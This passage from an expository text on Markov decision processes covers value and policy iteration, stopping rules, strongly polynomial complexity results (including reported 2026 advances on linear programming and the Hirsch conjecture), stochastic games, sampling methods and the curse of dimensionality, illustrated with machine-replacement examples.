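Each fixed-policy sweep still multiplies the error by about γ, so progress is slow when γ is 0.999. In *Inside madupite*, Gargiani, Sieber and colleagues (2025) therefore solve the policy's equations approximately with other methods, such as GMRES, a standard algorithm that combines the results of successive steps into the best approximation they allow. Apart from rounding errors, GMRES would solve the machine's two equations in at most two steps. The evaluation ends when the mismatch between the two sides of the policy's equations falls to a set fraction, such as a thousandth, of the mismatch in the optimality equation.

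Gargiani and colleagues compared their program with two packages that use modified policy iteration, on a random problem with 1,000 states, 500 actions and γ = 0.999. Their program took 1.21 seconds on one processor core. The packages took 2.54 and 2.38 seconds, and the faster of the two ran in parallel. Some of this difference may be due to code quality. A better test of the algorithms changed only the equation solver within a single program, on random problems with 100,000 states. The version equivalent to modified policy iteration became slow at high discount factors, while the discount factor hardly affected GMRES.

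Their method usually needs fewer than 20 rounds, though a pendulum-balancing problem took about 130. *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (2025) also reports that value iteration was slower than methods with evaluation steps in problems where the decision maker faces an opponent or plans for the worst case under uncertain probabilities.

### Updating one state at a time

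The sweep described above computes every new estimate from the old ones. The Gauss–Seidel version of value iteration instead overwrites each estimate as soon as it is computed, so later updates in the same sweep use the new value. In the machine example, updating the worn state before the good one brings both estimates within 0.01 of J* after 52 sweeps instead of 72.

But the policy becomes correct later, at sweep 19 instead of sweep 5. The cost-to-go estimate for a good machine now includes the latest estimate for a worn one, so the gap between them grows more slowly and it takes more sweeps before replacement looks worthwhile. Faster convergence of the costs-to-go does not guarantee that the best action is found sooner.

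The states can be updated in any order, and some more often than others. An update never raises the largest error, and it leaves the updated state with an error of at most γ times the largest. So once every state has been updated at least once, the largest error is at most γ times what it was. The estimates converge as long as every state keeps being updated.

The order of updates can greatly affect the speed. Suppose a worker must do a job of 100 steps in sequence, at a cost of 1 each, without discounting. Starting from estimates of 0, a program that updates the last step first gets the exact answer in one sweep of 100 updates, while one that updates the first step first needs 100 sweeps, or 10,000 updates. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, found a smaller effect in realistic problems, where value iteration was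 two to eight times slower with the states in random order than when it worked back from the end.

When the best order is not obvious, the program can choose it as it runs. It lists how much an update would change each state's estimated cost-to-go, and always updates the state with the largest change. After that, only the states that can lead directly to the updated one need a new place in the list. This prioritised order works well when most of the estimates are already right, for example after the price of one part changes. If nearly all of them are wrong, maintaining the list may take more computation than it saves.

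Another method divides the states into groups whose members can all reach one another. It solves the groups from last to first, so each can use the values already computed for later groups. This doesn't help with the machine, whose two states lead to each other and so form a single group, but Hartmanns and colleagues found that it substantially improved policy iteration and also helped linear programming.

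### When to stop without discounting

The stopping rules for value iteration depend on γ being below 1. Suppose an undiscounted process costs 0.0001 per stage and ends with probability 0.0001 after each stage. Its expected total cost is 1. Starting from 0, the first sweep changes the estimate by only 0.0001, so a rule that stops when changes fall below 0.001 would stop there, with an estimate 10,000 times too small.

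According to Hartmanns and colleagues, software for checking the safety of systems used such a rule for years. A safer method, interval iteration, keeps one guess below J* and another above it, and stops when they are close enough. By monotonicity, J* stays between them. The two guesses may never meet if the process can stay forever in some group of states at no cost, as the owner of the disused shed can. The program therefore first has to merge each such group into a single state.

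Policy iteration can also stop too early if the evaluation is inexact. Hartmanns and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first ends the game and wins with probability 0.1. The second ends the game with a tiny probability δ, with even odds of winning, and otherwise returns the player to the start. Always taking the second action wins with probability 0.5. But trying it once before going back to the first raises the probability of winning by only 0.4δ, and a larger evaluation error can hide this gain. The method may then stop with a policy that wins a fifth as often as the best one.

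Even linear programming, which is exact in theory, can give wrong answers because software rounds its numbers. In a test model that Hartmanns and colleagues built from two chains of states, the correct probability of success is 2/3. With chains of 20 states, ordinary value iteration gave 0.5. With longer chains, policy iteration and every linear-programming package that uses rounded arithmetic eventually gave wrong answers too. Tightening the packages' tolerances only moved the failure to longer chains. Exact arithmetic with fractions avoids the problem but takes longer.

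### Measured comparisons

The broadest recent comparison is also by Hartmanns and colleagues, who ran the methods on 80 undiscounted problems with a limit of 15 minutes each. The better of two implementations of ordinary value iteration gave 74 correct answers and 5 wrong ones. The best linear-programming package, with its default settings, gave 47 correct answers and 1 wrong one, and did not finish the other 32 problems. One implementation of interval iteration solved 77 problems without a wrong answer, but the other made errors, which its developers partly blame on bugs.

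The ranking of the methods depends on the problem. On a separate set of 200 numerically difficult problems from the monitoring of running systems, policy iteration and linear programming clearly did better than value iteration. Value iteration suits discounted problems with γ far below 1, especially if each action has few possible next states. Modified policy iteration suits problems with many actions, and policy iteration with a good equation solver suits problems with γ very close to 1.

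A program can also combine the methods by running a limited number of value-iteration sweeps and then starting policy iteration from the resulting greedy policy. Hartmanns and colleagues found that this made policy iteration faster on almost every problem. In the machine example, five sweeps starting from 0 already give the optimal policy, so policy iteration would need only one evaluation to confirm it.

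## How the work grows with the number of states

With N states and A actions in each state, a sweep of value iteration takes at most N²A multiplications, and evaluating one policy exactly takes about N³ operations. For 1,000 states, a computer can do either in seconds, so the total work depends mainly on how many sweeps or rounds the method needs.

### Polynomial and strongly polynomial time

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the input's length. The length includes the digits of every number, so changing a number from 2 to 2.000001 makes the input longer, and the algorithm may take more steps. An algorithm is *strongly polynomial* if its number of additions, multiplications, divisions and comparisons is bounded by a polynomial in how many numbers the input contains, regardless of how many digits they have.

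Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor, for example, is polynomial but not strongly polynomial. Its input is always two numbers, but it needs more divisions when those numbers have more digits.

In *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity*, Dadush, Koh and colleagues (2026) add a second condition, standard when the inputs are fractions, that the numbers arising during the computation must not become too long. Otherwise an algorithm could do an enormous computation in a few steps. For example, starting from 2 and squaring 30 times gives a number with more than 300 million digits.

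### Value iteration and close decisions

Value iteration is not strongly polynomial, even for a fixed discount factor. Suppose an office can buy a printer for 1.999 or rent one for 1 per stage forever, with γ = 0.5. Renting has a total discounted cost of 2, which is 0.001 more than buying. After n sweeps from a guess of 0, the greedy policy accounts for only the first n + 1 rental payments, whose discounted sum is 2 − 0.5ⁿ, so it selects buying only from the tenth sweep on.

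The greedy policy becomes correct at sweep 20 if the printer costs 1.999999 and at sweep 30 if it costs 1.999999999. Both versions of the problem have the same three states (undecided, renting and owning) and the same actions, and differ only in the price, which has more digits in the second.

Feinberg and Huang (2014) proved the general result in *The Value Iteration Algorithm Is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming*, also with a very small example. The number of sweeps can grow exponentially with the number of actions, because two costs can be arbitrarily close regardless of how many actions there are.

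An owner who would accept a loss of 0.001 can stop early and ignore the difference between the two kinds of bound. That difference matters to someone who wants an exactly optimal policy or wants to know whether a problem is hard because of its size or because of its numbers.

### Why policy iteration does not depend on the digits

Ye proved in 2011 that policy iteration and the simplex method with Dantzig's rule are both strongly polynomial when γ is fixed. The simplex result was surprising because Klee and Minty had shown in 1972 that Dantzig's rule can take exponentially many steps on other linear programs. Scherrer (2016) gave a sharper bound for policy iteration with a short proof.

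The proof uses the *loss* of each action, which is the extra cost of taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards. For a worn machine, replacing has a loss of 0 and running has a loss of 19.069 − 18.966, or about 0.103. The excess cost of a policy over J* is the expected discounted total of the losses of its actions. An owner who never replaces a worn machine incurs the loss of 0.103 at every stage, for a discounted total of 1.034, which is the difference between that policy's cost of 20 and the optimal cost of 18.966.

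Let ℓ be the largest loss of any action in the starting policy. The policy's largest excess cost is then at most ℓ/(1 − γ). Each round of policy iteration makes at least as much progress as a sweep of value iteration, so it multiplies the largest excess by at most γ. After k rounds the excess is at most

γᵏℓ/(1 − γ).

A policy's largest excess is at least as large as the loss of any of its actions. Once the largest excess falls below ℓ, the policy therefore no longer contains the action whose loss was ℓ. That action can never return, because the excess keeps falling. The same argument then applies to the worst remaining action, and so on until only optimal actions are left.

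With γ = 0.9, policy iteration takes at most 22 rounds to eliminate an action. A problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions in each has at most 9,000 non-optimal actions, so policy iteration finds an optimal policy within 198,000 rounds. This bound does not depend on the costs or probabilities. It is very loose, since Gargiani and colleagues usually needed fewer than 20 rounds on problems with many more states.

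The bound does depend on the discount factor γ, rising from 22 rounds to 459 at γ = 0.99 and 6,905 at γ = 0.999. A discount factor with 50 nines after the decimal point takes only 50 digits to write, but it raises the bound above 10^50, so this argument does not even establish polynomial time if γ is part of the input.

### A policy that counts in binary

Some dependence on γ is unavoidable for Howard's policy iteration, which changes the action in every state where it finds an improvement. Fearnley (2010) constructed average-reward problems on which it takes exponentially many rounds, and Hollanders and colleagues (2012) did the same for discounted problems. Both constructions need random transitions. For deterministic problems, the number of rounds in the worst known examples grew only with the square of the number of states, and some researchers conjectured that it never exceeds the number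 of state–action pairs.

In September 2026, Han Zhong and Yinyu Ye refuted this conjecture in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*. They built deterministic discounted problems with at most two actions per state on which Howard's method counts through the binary numbers one at a time.

Each bit of the counter has a state with two actions, one for 0 and one for 1. The decision maker visits the bits in order, returns to the first, and repeats this cycle forever. Every bit set to 1 adds a net reward on each trip. A bit's reward is at least twice that of the bit below it, so it exceeds the rewards of all lower bits combined. A policy that represents a larger number is therefore always better.

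In a simple version of this problem, Howard's method would set every bit to 1 in the first round, because each of these changes is an improvement. Zhong and Ye prevent this with a second copy of the counter and a set of connecting states. Adding 1 to the number then takes five rounds:

1. Every bit in the first copy changes to 1, while the second copy keeps the old number. At the same time, actions in some connecting states change at exactly the positions where the next number has a 0.
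2. These changes make 0 the better choice at those positions, so the first copy now holds the next number. Its route still ends in the old loop, however, so the decision maker passes through the new number only once.
3. The first copy's route closes into a loop of its own, which is worth more than the old one.
4. The states of the second copy switch to routes that lead into the new loop.
5. The second copy takes over the new number and forms its own loop again.

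With their simplest choice of rewards, a counter of d bits has 118d + 9 states and takes at least 5 × (2^d − 2) rounds:

| Bits | States | Rounds, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,189 | 5,110 |
| 20 | 2,369 | 5,242,870 |
| 30 | 3,549 | 5,368,709,110 |

These examples are consistent with Ye's earlier bound because their discount factors are extremely close to 1. For the 10-bit counter, the γ in the proof has more than 700 nines right after the decimal point, a value no machine owner would use. Zhong and Ye also give average-reward examples, which have no discount factor and at most four actions per state, so extreme discount factors are not the only source of difficulty. In another discounted family, the number of rounds grows faster than any polynomial even though every reward is a whole number from 0 to 88.

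Stopping early doesn't help either, because on the discounted examples Howard's method can take exponentially many rounds just to halve the gap between the starting policy and the best one.

Dantzig's rule, which changes only the action with the largest improvement and then evaluates the policy again, avoids this on deterministic problems. Post and Ye (2015) proved that it is strongly polynomial there for every discount factor. On the 4-bit counter, it can go from 0000 to 1000, 1100, 1110 and 1111, changing each bit only once. Howard's method changes many states at once using the same old values, and some of those changes work badly together, so it has to reverse them. Zhong and Ye attribute the difference to "algorithmic anarchy". They also prove that a version of Dantzig's rule is strongly polynomial for deterministic average-reward problems.

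Howard's method is still a reasonable choice in practice, because each round can achieve as much as many single changes and the bad cases are artificial. It has been observed to be fast on typical problems, but nobody can turn that observation into a polynomial guarantee for every γ.

### A linear program for every discount factor

The linear program for J* has N unknowns and one constraint for every state–action pair. The discount factor γ appears only in its coefficients, so a γ with 50 nines adds 50 digits to the input and does not multiply the work by 10^50. Khachiyan showed in 1979 that the ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time, so discounted MDPs have had a polynomial-time algorithm since then, even when γ is part of the input.

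That guarantee depends on the length of the numbers in the problem. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that longer numbers make each operation of the ellipsoid method slower and also increase the number of operations. Stephen Smale put the search for a strongly polynomial algorithm on his 1998 list of problems for the next century. On 20 October 2026, Dadush and colleagues still described the question as open.

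Partial answers already covered some decision problems. One concerns linear programs with at most two unknowns in each constraint, for which Dadush and colleagues had announced a strongly polynomial algorithm in 2024. Deterministic MDPs have this form, because each constraint

J(s) ≤ c(s,a) + γJ(s′)

contains only the present state and one next state. When chance plays a part, a single constraint can contain all N unknowns.

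OpenAI settled the general question on 24 November 2026 with a deterministic, strongly polynomial algorithm for all linear programs. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal AI model produced the nine manuscripts released that day. The proof checker Lean has verified the key claims of the one on linear programming.

The result for MDPs is inferred from their linear program. Scaling the transition probabilities by γ takes at most N²A multiplications, and the new algorithm can then solve the program in a number of arithmetic steps that depends only on N and A. The actions whose constraints hold with equality give an optimal policy. So discounted MDPs have a strongly polynomial algorithm even when γ is part of the input, and a discount factor with 700 nines takes longer only because each operation involves longer numbers.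 The same inference applies to average-cost problems, which also have a linear program.

This result answers a theoretical question but probably changes little for someone managing a machine, because a strongly polynomial bound can have a large exponent and the older methods usually finish in a few rounds.

### Short paths between policies

The same release contains a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which Kalai (2026) describes in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. The conjecture was that any two corners of a polytope are connected by a path whose number of edges is at most a polynomial in the dimension and the number of facets (the flat faces that bound the shape). Since the textbook simplex method moves along edges from corner to corner, Huiberts concludes that no version that visits only exact corners can run in polynomial time on every linear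 program.

She does not expect much practical effect. The smallest polytope in the construction has a dimension of about 10^(10^19), and real software slightly changes the numbers in the constraints or costs, which this model does not allow. Huiberts and her co-authors had already proved that the simplex method runs in polynomial time when the constraints are changed in this way.

In the dual linear program of a discounted MDP, each corner corresponds to a policy, and a simplex step changes the action in one state. Any two policies are therefore at most N steps apart, where N is the number of states, so the distance between corners is not an obstacle.

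Any policy can be turned into an optimal one in at most N steps, each of which changes the action in one state and improves the policy. If the current policy is not yet optimal, then in at least one state where it differs from a fixed optimal policy π*, switching to π*'s action must be an improvement. Otherwise, by the argument that proved policy iteration correct, π* could not have a lower cost. Each switch reduces the number of states where the two policies differ by one, so at most N switches are needed.

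A 30-bit counter has 3,549 states, so some sequence of at most 3,549 improving steps solves it, but Howard's method takes more than five billion rounds. The short sequence is hard to find because the decision maker does not know the optimal policy π* in advance.

### Games in which the players take turns

A linear program is no longer enough when an opponent controls some of the states. Suppose a machine's owner chooses the action in some states, and a saboteur who wants to maximise the cost chooses it in the others. In the owner's states, J(s) is the smallest of several quantities, so each of them is an upper bound on J(s). In the saboteur's states, J(s) is the largest, so each is a lower bound. Maximising the sum of the J(s) pushes the values towards the upper bounds but away from the lower bounds, and minimising it does the opposite.

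In these games of *perfect information*, only one player moves at a time and both know the state. If γ is fixed, a two-player version of policy iteration is strongly polynomial. Without a fixed γ, the question remained open much longer than it did for one player. In *A Convex Programming-based Algorithm for Mean Payoff Stochastic Games with Perfect Information*, Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues (2016) wrote that nobody knew whether a polynomial-time algorithm existed for the average-payoff version, even for games without chance.

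Applying the Bellman operator T repeatedly becomes slow as γ approaches 1, since the number of sweeps grows with 1/(1 − γ). *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (2026) gives a faster method that uses the contraction property to find an approximate fixed point of any ℓ∞ contraction, including the operator of a discounted game. A sufficiently accurate approximation then leads to an exact solution.

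*Quasipolynomial* growth is faster than polynomial but slower than exponential, because the exponent itself increases slowly with the size of the problem. For N = 1,000, a cubic algorithm takes about 10^9 steps, a quasipolynomial one that grows like N^(log₂N) takes about 10^30, and an exponential one that takes 2^N steps needs about 10^301. OpenAI had also found quasipolynomial algorithms for average-payoff, stochastic and parity games (a kind of game used in checking software), according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of its manuscripts as of 7 October.

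Kalai reports that the release of 24 November contains a polynomial-time algorithm for finding an optimal strategy in a stochastic zero-sum game with perfect information. According to *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, several versions of these games, including discounted and average-payoff ones, can be translated into one another in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one version can be used to solve the others in polynomial time too.

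For one decision maker with discounting, finding the optimal values is most of the work, since acting greedily on them gives an optimal policy. This is not true of average payoffs, because all the states of a game may have the same average, and then the averages alone don't show which move is better. *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (2026) shows that finding optimal strategies when the values are known is as hard as solving the game without them.

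Shapley's games, in which both players move at the same time, can have irrational values even when all the input numbers are rational. The guard who watches two doors had an expected loss of exactly 4/3. If the thief could take 5 from behind the front door instead of 6, the loss would be (√24 − 3)/1.5, or about 1.266. This number is irrational, so no finite sequence of adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing the input numbers can produce it. An algorithm for such a game can only approximate the value or describe it indirectly, for example as the solution of a quadratic equation.

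### Dividing the work among processors

A large computer can divide the states of one sweep among thousands of processors, but the sweeps must run one after another. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) gives a reason to think that no algorithm can avoid this. It proves that finite-horizon, discounted and average-cost problems are all *P-complete*, which means that any problem solvable in polynomial time can easily be translated into an MDP. If a parallel algorithm with a polynomial number of processors could solve every MDP in a number of steps that grows only like a power of log N, then the same would be true of every polynomial-time problem, which most researchers consider very unlikely.

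Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that deterministic problems are an exception. Let Dₙ(i,k) be the least cost of going from state i to state k in exactly n stages, without discounting. A trip of 2n stages passes through some state j halfway, so

D₂ₙ(i,k) = min over j of [Dₙ(i,j) + Dₙ(j,k)].

Ten doublings cover 1,024 stages, and within each doubling the processors can work on all the pairs (i,k) at once. Doubling fails when chance is involved, because the decision maker cannot choose the state in which the first half ends. The best actions in the first half depend on the costs-to-go from all the states that might be reached, so a table of pairs isn't enough to find those actions.

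On a single processor, a doubling takes about N³ additions, as does the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, the standard dynamic program for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places in a network.

### Sampling the next state

All the methods so far use the transition probabilities, of which there can be N²A. A decision maker who has a simulator can avoid this. For any state and action, the simulator draws a next state with the correct probabilities, and the average of J over many draws estimates the expected cost-to-go. The number of draws needed for a given accuracy depends on how much J varies, not directly on the number of possible next states.

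Sidford, Wang and colleagues (2018) made this nearly as efficient as possible in *Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexities for Solving Markov Decision Processes with a Generative Model*. If the cost of each stage is between 0 and 1, their method finds a policy within ε of optimal, with high probability, using about

NA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

draws and a similar amount of time, apart from logarithmic factors. It saves draws by first estimating the expected value of a reference guess accurately. In later sweeps it samples only the difference between the current guess and the reference. This difference is small, so a few draws are enough.

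Azar, Munos and Kappen had proved in 2013 that no method can solve every problem with substantially fewer draws. The 2018 guarantee applied only when ε was below 1. In *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2020), Li and colleagues extended the optimal rate to larger values of ε. Their simpler method estimates all the probabilities from the draws and then solves the estimated problem.

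Sampling saves work only when actions have many possible next states. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 100,000 draws for each state and action. Value iteration can guarantee an equally good policy after 72 sweeps. If every action in a problem with a million states can lead to any of them, those sweeps take 72 million multiplications for each state and action, about 700 times the number of draws. But if each action has only three possible next states, as in many practical models, the sweeps take 216 multiplications, and sampling takes far more work.

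Ten times the accuracy requires 100 times as many draws, and lengthening the horizon by raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 requires 1,000 times as many. Sampling suits a decision maker who has a simulator but no table of probabilities, and who can accept a policy that is only close to optimal.

Even this method has to examine every state and action. The work of solving an MDP is polynomial in the number of states, so the main difficulty is how many states there are. A warehouse that stocks 20 products, each at one of 10 levels, has 10^20 states. At a billion operations a second, even one operation per state would take about 3,000 years.

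## Why the number of states becomes so large

The number of states grows quickly because it is the product of the number of values each variable can take. Suppose a factory records the wear of each machine on a scale of 100 levels. One machine has 100 states, but a state for six machines has to include the wear of all six, so there are 100⁶ = 10¹² combinations. A table with one 8-byte number for each state takes up 8 terabytes, roughly the capacity of a large hard disk. Each additional machine multiplies the size of the table by 100, so seven machines need 800 terabytes and eight need 80,000.

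This exponential growth with the number of variables is called the *curse of dimensionality*. It is consistent with the polynomial bounds for problems whose states are listed one by one. Rust (1997), in *Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, notes that the complexity of the same problem is polynomial in the number of states and actions but exponential in the number of variables that describe them.

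The owner needs a joint table for the six machines only if something connects them. If each machine wears out independently and their costs add up, the owner can solve six separate problems with 100 states each. But if a customer cancels an order when total output falls too low, the decision to replace one machine depends on the wear of the other five.

### Where the phrase comes from

In his 1953 address, Bellman complained of a "price of excessive dimensionality" that could strain even the most modern computers of the time. He meant the computation needed to maximise over whole sequences of decisions at once, which dynamic programming avoids.

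Bellman used the phrase "curse of dimensionality" in the preface to his 1957 book *Dynamic Programming*, when discussing the maximisation of functions of many variables. Rust knew of no earlier use, but was not sure that Bellman had coined it. Bellman's RAND paper of May 1957, *Multi-Dimensional Maximization and Dynamic Programming*, also discusses the difficulty of such problems and some special types that dynamic programming can handle.

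The recursion avoids exponential growth in work as the number of decisions increases, but the number of states still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In the 1950s the first obstacle was memory. In *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming* (1959), Bellman and Dreyfus proposed using extra computing time, which was expensive, in place of extra memory, "which does not exist". RAND's computer could hold 4,096 numbers in main memory, while a table for two state variables with 100 levels each needs 10,000. By 1962 they were writing about "overcoming" the curse of dimensionality by approximating functions with polynomials.

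### States, actions and random outcomes

Powell counts three curses of dimensionality, one each for states, actions and random outcomes. All three affect the factory. The owner can run or replace each of the six machines, which gives 2⁶ = 64 actions. If each machine's wear can take any of three values at the next stage, there are 3⁶ = 729 possible outcomes for each action. One sweep of value iteration therefore takes up to

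10¹² × 64 × 729 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁶

multiplications, or about a year and a half at a billion a second. A seventh machine multiplies this by 600: 100 for the states, 2 for the actions and 3 for the outcomes.

Large numbers of states, actions and outcomes need different remedies. Sampling from a simulator helps with the outcomes. The owner can sometimes find the best action without listing every action, for example when the cost-to-go is a simple enough function of the action that an optimisation program can minimise it directly. Neither remedy reduces the number of states, and an exact table needs an entry for every state that can arise.

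A price can sometimes replace a state variable. Suppose a manager considers a series of projects that each use some money and some warehouse space, with 100 units of each available. The state is the amount of each that remains, so there are 101² = 10,201 possible states. If the manager instead charges every project a price per unit of space, the state only needs to include the remaining money, and there are 101 possible states. The manager solves this smaller problem at different prices until the chosen projects use the available space. Trying twenty prices takes 2,020 table entries per stage instead of 10,201. However, if projects are indivisible, there may be no price at which the chosen projects use exactly the available space, and the result may not be optimal.

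### The error of a grid

Wear, prices and water levels are continuous, so a table of 100 levels only approximates them. The simplest approximation divides each variable's range into equal cells, computes the cost-to-go at the centre of each cell, and uses that value for the whole cell.

Suppose the state is a single number between 0 and 1 and J* never changes faster than L per unit. If the cells have width h, no state is more than h/2 from a centre, so reading the correct J* from a table gives an error of at most Lh/2. The computed table has a larger error, because every stage rounds the state again. Let d be the largest error of the computed table. One application of the Bellman operator shrinks it to at most γd, and rounding then adds at most Lh/2. So d is at most γd + Lh/2, which means

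d ≤ Lh / (2(1 − γ)).

With L = 5, γ = 0.9 and 100 cells, the error is at most 0.25. Reducing this bound to 0.025 requires 1,000 cells. With six state variables, if L limits the change in J* when all of them move together, the same two bounds require 10¹² and 10¹⁸ cells. In general, making the bound ten times smaller multiplies the number of cells by 10ⁿ, where n is the number of state variables.

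If the slope of J* changes only gradually, drawing straight lines between grid points gives an error that falls with h² instead of h. Ten times the accuracy then multiplies the number of grid points by only about 3.2ⁿ, which is still exponential in n. However, J* is often less smooth than the costs and probabilities that determine it, because it can have a kink where the best action changes, for example at the level of wear where replacement becomes the better choice.

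### A bound that applies to every method

Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989), in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, asked whether a cleverer method could avoid this growth. In their problems the state consists of n numbers between 0 and 1 and the action of m such numbers. The cost of a stage and the probability density of the next state are *Lipschitz continuous*, which means that they never change faster than some constant K per unit. An algorithm learns about the problem by asking for the cost and the density at points that it chooses. To guarantee an error of at most ε in J*, any algorithm needs a number of questions of the order of

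1 / ((1 − γ)²ε)^(2n+m),

apart from a constant factor that may depend on n, m and K.

The exponent is the number of variables in a table of transition probabilities: n for the present state, m for the action and n for the next state. With six state variables and one action variable, the exponent is 13, so halving the permitted error multiplies the work by 2¹³ = 8,192.

The term in brackets is the necessary grid spacing. The slope of J* can be of the order of 1/(1 − γ), because a small change in the state can alter the probabilities of costs-to-go that are of that order. Rounding at every stage contributes a second factor of 1/(1 − γ), as in the formula for d above. One of the two factors disappears if the process satisfies a *mixing condition*, under which certain next states have at least some minimum probability density whatever the present state and action. The starting state then soon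 has little effect on the process, so J* cannot be so steep.

The proof uses an adversary who changes the problem at points the algorithm has not queried. The original problem has one state variable, x, and one action variable, u. The cost of a stage equals x, and the next state, y, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the action. The proof divides the space of all combinations of y, x and u into cubes with sides of length δ. If δ is 0.01, there are a million cubes, and an algorithm that makes 250,000 queries leaves at least three quarters of them unqueried.

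In some of the untouched cubes, the adversary slightly raises the density of low next states, which have lower costs, and reduces the density of high ones by the same amount. The Lipschitz condition limits the height of each change to about δ. A large share of the states now have an action that makes a low-cost next state slightly more likely. Over all later stages, this lowers the optimal cost by an amount of order δ/(1 − γ). The algorithm's output does not change, because it received the same answers as before. If the two optimal costs differ by more than 2ε, that output must be wrong by more than ε for at least one of the two problems. To prevent this, the algorithm must query enough cubes to keep δ at most of order (1 − γ)ε.

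This gives the bound with mixing. For the bound without it, Chow and Tsitsiklis used a process that stays forever in a region where every stage has cost 1. The adversary adds a small hidden chance of escaping to a region where every stage has cost 0. One escape reduces the total cost by up to 1/(1 − γ), which accounts for the extra factor.

One grid method that comes close to the bound first solves the problem on a coarse grid, then uses the solution as the starting guess on a grid with half the spacing, and so on. With two state variables and one action variable, a sweep takes 32 times as long after each halving, so the coarse grids add little to the total work. The total matches the bound when the mixing condition holds and otherwise exceeds it by a factor of at most about 1/(1 − γ).

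The bound does not depend on any unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP, because it counts questions and allows unlimited arithmetic between them. It is a worst-case result for algorithms that assume only that the functions are Lipschitz. Stronger assumptions may allow much faster algorithms. Rust mentions that problems with linear state dynamics and quadratic costs can be solved in polynomial time in any number of dimensions. Chow and Tsitsiklis expected a lower exponent for problems with smoother costs and densities.

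Two less demanding tasks are about as hard. Computing the cost of a single fixed policy takes the same number of questions with m = 0, which is still exponential in n. Allowing large errors in a few states does not change the bound, as long as the average error over all states is small. The 1989 paper also extended the bound to finding a near-optimal policy without computing J*, but Chow and Tsitsiklis (2007), in *Errata “The Complexity of Dynamic Programming”*, withdrew their short argument for this extension. They thought the claim was most likely true and that constructions similar to their own would prove it.

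### Random grids

Choosing points at random can avoid the curse of dimensionality in some other problems. For example, one can estimate the average of a function of 20 variables by taking the mean of its values at N random points. The typical error is proportional to 1/√N regardless of the number of variables, whereas a grid with only 10 values of each variable would need 10²⁰ points.

Rust applied this idea to problems with continuous states and a finite number of actions, such as when to replace a durable good or when to retire. His method has four steps:

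1. Draw N states at random and keep them for the whole computation.
2. For each of these states and each action, look up the probability density of moving to each of the N states, and scale these N numbers so that they add up to 1.
3. Run value iteration on the N states, with the scaled numbers as transition probabilities.
4. To find the cost-to-go of any other state, compute its scaled numbers in the same way and apply the Bellman operator once.

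The fourth step avoids interpolating between the sampled states. Interpolating a general function of many variables is subject to the curse of dimensionality, even with randomized methods.

Rust proved that the expected largest error is at most proportional to d/√N, where d is the number of state variables and N is the number of states used. A number of states of the order of d²/ε² is therefore enough for an expected error of ε. A sweep goes through every pair of states, so its work is of the order of d⁴/ε⁴. For the same ε, doubling the number of variables multiplies this work by 16, whereas it would square the number of points in a grid.

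Random methods can break the curse of dimensionality only if the number of actions is finite. Otherwise, a decision problem with γ = 0 and a single state amounts to finding the lowest point of an arbitrary function of the action, and Yudin and Nemirovsky proved in the 1970s that random methods cannot break the curse for that problem.

Bray (2022), in *A Comment on “Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality”*, found that Rust's result covers far fewer problems than it seems to. Rust's error bound contains a constant for the maximum of the transition density. Rust introduced it for "notational convenience", but the proof holds only if the constant grows no faster than a polynomial in d, which is a strong restriction.

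Suppose today's state and action confine each variable tomorrow to one half of its range. The density of each variable is then 2 on the permitted half. For d independent variables, the joint density is 2^d, and only one random state in 2^d is a possible next state. With 40 variables, that is about one in 10¹², so a sample of a million states would almost certainly contain no possible next state. Rust described this in a companion paper as a needle-in-a-haystack problem.

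If the density may not exceed d³, the limit with 100 variables is a million, or about 2^19.9, so the current state and action can confine at most 19 variables to half their range. With 1,000 variables, they can confine at most 29. The remaining variables have to be almost unpredictable. Bray proved more generally that Rust's method breaks the curse of dimensionality only if the problem is close to one in which all but about log(d) of the d variables behave like random noise, unaffected by earlier states and actions.

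These noisy variables may still affect the cost of the stage in which they occur, as the weather affects the day's sales. But they barely help predict later stages, so there is little need to include them in the table. If 58 of 64 variables are pure noise, the owner can average over them and build a grid for the other six. With 100 levels each, this grid has 10¹² states, as many as the earlier table. More generally, if only log₂(d) variables matter later, an ordinary grid with 100 levels for each has about d^6.6 points, which is polynomial in d. Rust's method still has an advantage, because its user does not have to know which variables are noise.

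Sampling some states more often than others does not remove the limit. Bray (2021), in *Rust's Algorithm Under a General Sampling Density*, shows that the number of variables that depend substantially on the past still cannot exceed the order of log(d), and only the form of the noise changes. The method draws its states once, but different present states lead to different parts of the state space, so no single sample can concentrate on all of them.

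Bray's argument concerns Rust's algorithm and does not rule out every random method. Bray also gives a simpler proof that the algorithm works when the error only has to be small on average over the states, provided costs and densities grow at most polynomially with d. This proof needs no Lipschitz condition.

### Problems described by rules

The curse of dimensionality also affects problems with no continuous variables. Suppose a factory has 40 machines in a row, each good or worn, and a machine wears out faster if the one to its left is worn. There are 2⁴⁰, or about 10¹², states, although one short rule for each machine is enough to describe the whole problem.

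The optimal cost-to-go need not have such a short description. After one stage, a machine's condition depends on its neighbour's. After two stages, it also depends on the next machine along, and after 39 stages, the first machine can affect the last.

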